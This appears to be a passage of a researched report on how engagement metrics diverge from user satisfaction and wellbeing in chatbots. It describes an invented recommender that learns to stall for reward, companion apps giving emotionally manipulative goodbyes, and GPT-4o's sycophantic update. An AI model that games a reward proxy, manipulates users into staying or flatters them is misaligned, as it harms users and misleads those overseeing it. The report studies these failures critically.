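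Satisfaction still rises in this table, but more slowly than engagement. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the proxy is off by a very large amount. When such errors are common enough, raising the proxy further can become useless or harmful.

Selecting longer conversations can favor satisfying ones, but selecting only the very longest can favor failures. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 conversations last 30 turns or fewer, and that the longer ones among them are more satisfying. In the other ten, a fault makes users repeat themselves for more than 50 turns. The longest 100 conversations then include 90 good ones, but the longest ten are all bad. The team that trained Alana's ranker on conversation length avoided this problem by first removing the longest 5% of conversations.

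### A recommender that withholds its answer

Training does more than select from existing conversations, because it changes what the system does. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out different responses, and the training makes those with a higher reward more likely. Suppose the reward for a film recommender is the number of turns, and three kinds of behaviour are possible:

| What the recommender does | Turns | User's satisfaction |
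|---|---|---|
| Suggests an adequate film | 5 | 3 |
| Finds a better film, which the user asks more about | 7 | 4 |
| Promises a perfect film, asks four more questions, then suggests the adequate one | 9 | 2 |

Before training, the recommender never withholds its answer, so longer conversations are more satisfying. During training, it happens to ask an extra question before naming a film, and the reward goes up. Training makes such delays more common until the recommender routinely withholds its answer, without any intention to deceive. Stalling earns more turns with almost any user, whereas finding a better film requires knowledge of films and of the user's taste. A developer extrapolating from the old conversations would expect users to rate their satisfaction with a nine-turn conversation at 5, but they rate it at 2.

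Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, a form of the causal mechanism, and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades, which improves the grades but teaches the students nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a system that learns to favour length may produce long answers that are no more informative.

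ChatGPT developed a milder habit of this kind, ending replies with teasers such as "you'll never believe". OpenAI promised in March 2026 to reduce them, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. Users had complained that the teasers were there to drive engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. There is no evidence that OpenAI had rewarded longer conversations, and the habit could also have come from raters who like offers of further help. When it launched the model that month, OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that problems of tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks.

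### Games in the Alexa Prize

People can also learn to exploit a proxy, as teams did in the first Alexa Prize. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average number of turns jumped twice in 2017, at the end of the semifinals and in the last week of September. Teams had added games and quizzes to get longer conversations and higher ratings. Amazon told them to remove the games and quizzes both times, and did not allow these techniques in 2018.

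Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of backfiring incentive a "cobra effect". The name comes from a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A quiz similarly adds turns without any progress in conversation. But the games may still have satisfied users, even though Amazon wanted a chatbot that could converse. Khatri and colleagues don't report how users rated the games. On SlugBot, a 2018 entrant, conversations with games had slightly higher ratings than chat about a topic. SlugBot's use of games also suggests that the ban didn't cover every kind of game.

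Conversations got longer in 2018 anyway, averaging 12.6 turns by the end of the semifinals, up from 10.1 a year earlier. Average ratings were also 10% higher. Amazon had improved its speech recognition and given the teams better software, so length and ratings probably rose together because the chatbots were better.

### Training on engagement at Chai

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, chose engagement as its goal from the start. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the method:

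1. They collected 50 million excerpts from users' conversations, each ending with a chatbot response, and labelled the response by what the user did next.
2. They trained a small language model, called a reward model, to predict the label.
3. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four responses, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.
4. They compared this chatbot in A/B tests with the same chatbot without the reward model.

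One label recorded whether the user kept talking, and another recorded whether the user accepted the response or pressed a button to get a different one. A 30-day test compared reward models trained on each label separately and on both together. Retention is the share of new users who were still using the chatbot on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different response | Retention |
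|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the labels used to train the reward model, the one that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Training the model to predict acceptance barely changed conversation length but raised retention about twice as much. If the margins that Irvine and colleagues give are standard errors, the difference in retention is about two standard errors, so the order could still be due to chance. All the percentages are relative, so if 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, a 30% increase would mean that 13% stayed with one.

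*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) also reports that users of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot, who had very long sessions had fewer of them, and that the most frequent users had shorter sessions.

Irvine and colleagues report increases in conversation length of up to 70% in other tests, but they did not measure whether users were more satisfied or better off. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return. Their closest measure of quality was how often users requested a different response. These requests fell by about 8%, which suggests that users disliked fewer responses. The app also asked for star ratings on 5% of responses. They trained some reward models on these ratings but judged those models by conversation length too, and they don't report whether any reward model improved the ratings.

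They also found that conversation length depends on more than what the chatbot writes. Delaying each response by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%.

### Companions that resist goodbyes

A goodbye is a useful test of what engagement measures, because the user has just said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how chatbots respond to one in six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The share ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth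 app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, had none.

The audit does not show why the chatbots reply like this. The companies may have tuned them for engagement, but a chatbot could also have picked up clingy goodbyes from fiction. Chai is known to have trained on engagement, and it had the lowest share of these replies among the five.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effects of such replies. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange with one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 whether they would consider giving up the app.

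| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply led to more messages than the neutral one, but many of these messages were further attempts to leave. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they wanted to go. Some were just polite, and one asked the chatbot whether it was threatening them.

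De Freitas and colleagues also asked whether people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" after a 15-minute conversation raised curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment was 57 with the promise and 58 without it. The pattern was the same after five minutes. Enjoyment therefore doesn't explain the extra messages. But the researchers asked people whether continuing would be fun, so the answers don't measure satisfaction with the whole conversation.

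When the reply was clingy or coercive, anger also made people write more, but not stay longer. A developer who counted messages would count an irritated correction as a success, just like a friendly question.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, recognised the problem by 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

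In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which measure approval rather than time spent or return visits. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much of the problem came from the clicks.

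Giving a useful signal too much weight can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. In an invented example, the honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.82. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.75, despite its lower score on the main reward.

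OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on prepared questions | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI launched the update because users reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers and usage patterns. Training had already used the clicks as a reward signal, so the A/B test partly measured the same proxy again. Asking users to rate their satisfaction right after the conversation might not have helped either, because people who enjoy flattery may rate it highly.

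OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

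### What companies say about time spent

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it still pays attention to another engagement signal, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

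The same post introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested such reminders months earlier, after a study with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The company adopted the reminders only after reports of severe effects on some users.

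OpenAI still presents frequent use as progress. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) calls it "deepened" use when people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement about return visits, but it doesn't show that the company trains models to prolong conversations. The removal of teaser endings in March is some evidence against it. Outsiders can't tell without knowing which signals OpenAI rewards, how much weight each has, and whether it launches changes that help users but reduce use.

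Other companies are more open about wanting engagement. Irvine and colleagues write that commercial operators often make retention their main goal. Meta's method for predicting A/B test results ranks candidate models by expected engagement.

### The case for engagement

The most practical reason for developers to use engagement data is that there is so much of it. Chai could label every response without asking users for ratings. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Star ratings were scarcer and less informative, since 84% were the maximum of four stars.

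More data reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that affects every conversation. A million conversations with the film recommender that withholds its answer would establish precisely that stalling produces nine turns, but not that users dislike it. The abundance of engagement data is therefore a strong reason to use engagement as a proxy only when developers have checked that the behaviour they reward also satisfies users.

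Engagement also reflects what people choose to do, which can show their preferences more accurately than their stated opinions. Someone may give a good rating out of politeness, but continuing a conversation takes time. Choices are the strongest evidence when their meaning is clear, as when a Chai user asks for a different response. They are weaker evidence when the system has influenced them. Most people who answered a system's manipulative goodbye were still trying to leave, so their messages did not show a preference for more conversation.

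Even when people freely choose a product, it may not be good for them. When OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users who were attached to it protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of daily users, still used GPT-4o every day. Their loyalty is good evidence that they valued the model, but it doesn't show whether the model benefited them.

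Finally, people tend to leave products that they can see are failing them, so a company that tracks retention should eventually notice a bad change of this kind. This supports using retention more than it supports using conversation length. At Chai, reducing unwanted responses kept more users than prolonging conversations did, and some ChatGPT users said they left over the teaser endings. But retention doesn't reveal failures that users don't recognise. The programmers who trusted Copilot's wrong answers about privacy requirements had no reason to switch assistants.

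Not every manipulative tactic drives people away. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, clingy and coercive replies made people more inclined to give up the app. Replies that promised "one more thing" produced the most extra messages with no detectable increase in the intention to leave, even though people rated them as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. However, people had read only one such reply and might react differently if they saw one every evening for a month.

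## Do engaged and satisfied users end up better off?

Even if engagement tracks satisfaction, satisfaction may not be the right target, because a user can be happy with a conversation that leaves them with a false belief or a damaged friendship. Satisfaction is only a surrogate for benefits outside the conversation, such as better health, relationships or decisions. To test how good a surrogate it is, researchers have to vary how appealing a system is and measure what happens to its users over the following weeks.

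### A month with a friendlier model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

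Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the same model. To make the versions, they found a direction in the model's internal activity, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted different amounts of it. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had human experiences, while the least was cold and formal. This method gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily undo it by asking the model to behave differently. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

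The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 points |
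| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A short A/B test would have favoured the relationship-seeking versions. Users rated them 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. At that pace, the advantage would have disappeared within another two and a half weeks, but the trial ended before then. The difference in helpfulness stayed close to zero throughout.

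The greater appeal did not improve people's health. Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the four weeks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the friendlier versions can't have done much more good or harm on average than the colder ones. The comparison doesn't show how either group would have fared without an AI model.

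The choice of subject had a similar effect. Emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates at first, but people who had them for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations).

Engagement and attachment peaked at the moderately friendly setting and were lower at the friendliest. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 other models and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to the moderately friendly one.

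### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues explain the falling appeal and growing attachment with a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the motivation to seek it out. The two usually go together, but wanting can grow while liking falls.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) traces the distinction between wanting and liking to experiments on rats in the 1980s. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in brain areas involved in reward never ate or drank voluntarily. Yet when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as usual. They still liked sweetness but no longer wanted it. In Robinson and Berridge's 1993 theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive in vulnerable people, so the urge grows even if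 the pleasure does not. In a ten-year study they cite, people who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

If people can also want to use a conversational system without liking it, return visits are a doubtful sign of satisfaction, because they reflect wanting. Someone who opens a film assistant every evening but enjoys it less each week logs as many visits as someone who opens it every evening and enjoys it more.

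Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in individual participants. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the model, and wanting by how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Liking and wanting moved in the same direction for most people. But among those whose wanting rose, about a third liked the model less. If return visits followed wanting, a company that judged success by return visits would count these people as successes. Relationship-seeking versions led to about one additional case of rising wanting and falling liking for every 23 people. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was one additional case for every 11, compared with people who debated policy with a colder version.

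Kirk and colleagues call this combination a signal of dependency, which is a strong term for the evidence. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny decline in liking counted as much as a steep one. The increase in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and sadness that something is ending is different from an urge to open an app. Because the researchers paid people to come back, attendance in the trial doesn't measure voluntary return visits.

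The theory's scope is also somewhat uncertain. Robinson and Berridge developed it for drugs, though they now think it also applies to some people with behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats a gap between wanting and liking as an exception that often involves artificial interference with the dopamine system.

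The behavioural evidence is mixed. At the end of the four-week trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but the share did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no sign that a companion chatbot was especially habit-forming. Participants used either the chatbot or word games every day for 21 days. Afterwards, 14 of 65 people (22%) continued with the chatbot, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) for the word games.

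A company can check whether return visits are a good sign by asking the same users for ratings over several weeks. If they visit more often but give lower ratings, the company should not count the extra visits as a success.

### Users who prefer flattery

The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so Kirk's trials can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied flattery directly in five experiments with 3,075 people. The experiments compared a version of GPT-4o that affirmed the user's views with a neutral version that presented several perspectives. Some also included a version that questioned the user's views.

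In one experiment, 500 people described a personal problem and talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

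The longest experiment followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with either a flattering or a neutral version of an AI model, and a control group had none. Participants who used the flattering version found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one. A developer who looked only at ratings of the conversations would have chosen the flattering version.

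But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version (d = 0.20). If one person were chosen at random from each group and the ratings followed a bell curve, the person with the flattering version would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. Users of the flattering version did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an AI model that makes people feel understood without any effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends and family.

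This result needs some caution because satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure. Only one of the four main outcomes clearly differed between the two versions. People with the flattering version were closer to preferring AI over friends and family for advice, but they felt just as understood by other people and were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. The comparison also can't show whether flattery lowered social satisfaction or the neutral version raised it. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so flattery may matter less in ordinary conversations.

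### Ratings before and after acting on advice

Experiments with volunteers may miss rare but serious harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They searched for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, replace their values with the AI's judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, the AI might confirm without caveat that a user with common symptoms has a rare disease.

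According to Anthropic, only about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgements and one in 6,000 to distort actions. To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the thumbs-up rate in all rated conversations with the rate in those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and with the rate in those with signs that distortion had happened, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message the AI had drafted.

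| What the conversation could distort | Share of thumbs-up where there was potential | Share of thumbs-up where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users often approved of risky conversations at the time, but were less positive when they had acted on the advice. The method may partly explain this reversal, because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases. Users who sent a message on the assistant's advice and were glad they did would have been harder to detect.

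False beliefs are more troubling because users who had apparently adopted them still gave good ratings, much like the programmers who trusted Copilot's wrong answers. Asking people again later would not reveal this kind of harm.

The high ratings don't prove that users prefer distorted answers to sound ones, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and users who rate answers may differ from those who don't. But there is still a risk for training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

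### Heavy users and loneliness

Time spent is an even less certain guide to harm or benefit than ratings. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the OpenAI and MIT study that preceded ChatGPT's reminders to take a break. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

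None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes, but they did change engagement. In an earlier version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report that people with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text. This 42% increase made no detectable difference to loneliness or the other outcomes, though some of the extra time may come from speech taking longer than reading.

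The earlier version reported benefits of voice over text after adjusting for time spent. But the type of chatbot affected how much time people spent, so the adjustment could distort the comparison.

People who spent more time with the chatbot than others were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after adjustment for their starting levels. This doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely. Someone who breaks up with a partner in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result. The link between time spent and problematic use is also partly a matter of definition, since the questionnaire includes questions about excessive use. In an article republished by MIT Media Lab, *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful.

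*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found the opposite pattern among people who talked to a chatbot for seven days. Those who sent more messages had a larger fall in loneliness (p = 0.046), but those who wrote longer messages did not. This result is also open to other explanations, because participants decided how much to write. People who were already feeling better may have sent more messages.

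### Benefits, time spans and small effects

Kirk and colleagues cite earlier studies that report better mood, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts among users of conversational systems. They note that their own results apply to a general-purpose model, not one designed for therapy. But benefits measured right after a conversation may not last. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) makes this criticism of an early study in which structured chatbot dialogues improved well-being, because the researchers measured it only once, in a laboratory.

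Two longer studies show that trust in an adviser doesn't guarantee results. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 2,302 UK participants, people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about matters such as their health. Three quarters of them later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the follow-up at two weeks, which may be too soon for a new job or a better diet to make a difference.

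In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people used a chatbot that coached them to be more physically active. Users trusted an empathetic version more than a plain one. Step counts also favoured the empathetic version, but the difference in weekly changes was not statistically significant. Eighteen people dropped out before the end of the six-week study, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

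| Study | Time span | Outcomes outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Emotional and social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Satisfaction with social contact, time with others, intellectual humility |
| Sharma and colleagues | Single conversations | Signs of false beliefs, distorted value judgements and regretted actions |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Loneliness, time with others, dependence, problematic use |
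| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One week | Loneliness |
| Luettgau and colleagues | About two weeks | Following advice, well-being |
| *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* | Six weeks | Step counts |

None of these studies followed the same people for more than six weeks, while many people have used AI assistants for years. Small effects could grow over years of use, or disappear as people get used to the system. The friendlier versions in Kirk's study lost appeal over time, which shows that results can change considerably within a month.

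A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a minority of users. Most people would not notice a change of 0.05 standard deviations, but the same average could arise if one person in 20 changed by a full standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same.

### Is it paternalistic to look beyond satisfaction?

If people are satisfied with a system, it may seem paternalistic to give them one they like less because someone else thinks it is better for them. The evidence partly supports this objection. In the flattery experiment, the preference for flattery was clear, but the average harm was small and uncertain. Many of the users in the Claude conversations had asked for exactly the kind of help they got. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may reflect a lasting desire to defer to others, and that deference is not a problem in itself. They also argue that an AI that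 replaces the user's values with its own, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering the user too.

The objection is weaker when users' own judgements conflict. In Kirk's trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging after a month than they had at first. A company that gives more weight to the later ratings is still following its users' opinions. The same is true if someone gives a drafted message a thumbs-up but the next day regrets sending it, and the company gives more weight to the regret.

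Harms that users never notice are harder to assess. If a user remains happy with a false belief, someone else has to decide that it is false. An outsider's judgment is easier to justify about a mistaken medical diagnosis than about whether a lonely person spends too many evenings with a chatbot, because the lonely person may know the drawbacks and still prefer the company.

One way to respect users' choices is to tell them more about the consequences. The people who chose the flattering version didn't know it might make them less satisfied with their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings or clear descriptions of each style would change such choices. They doubt that offering a choice of styles is enough, since most people chose flattery even after trying the alternatives. They expect changes to the models themselves to matter more.

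Such changes don't have to take flattery away from people who want it, since they can ask a neutral assistant for encouragement. But a user who wants an honest opinion may not realise that a flattering assistant hasn't given one.
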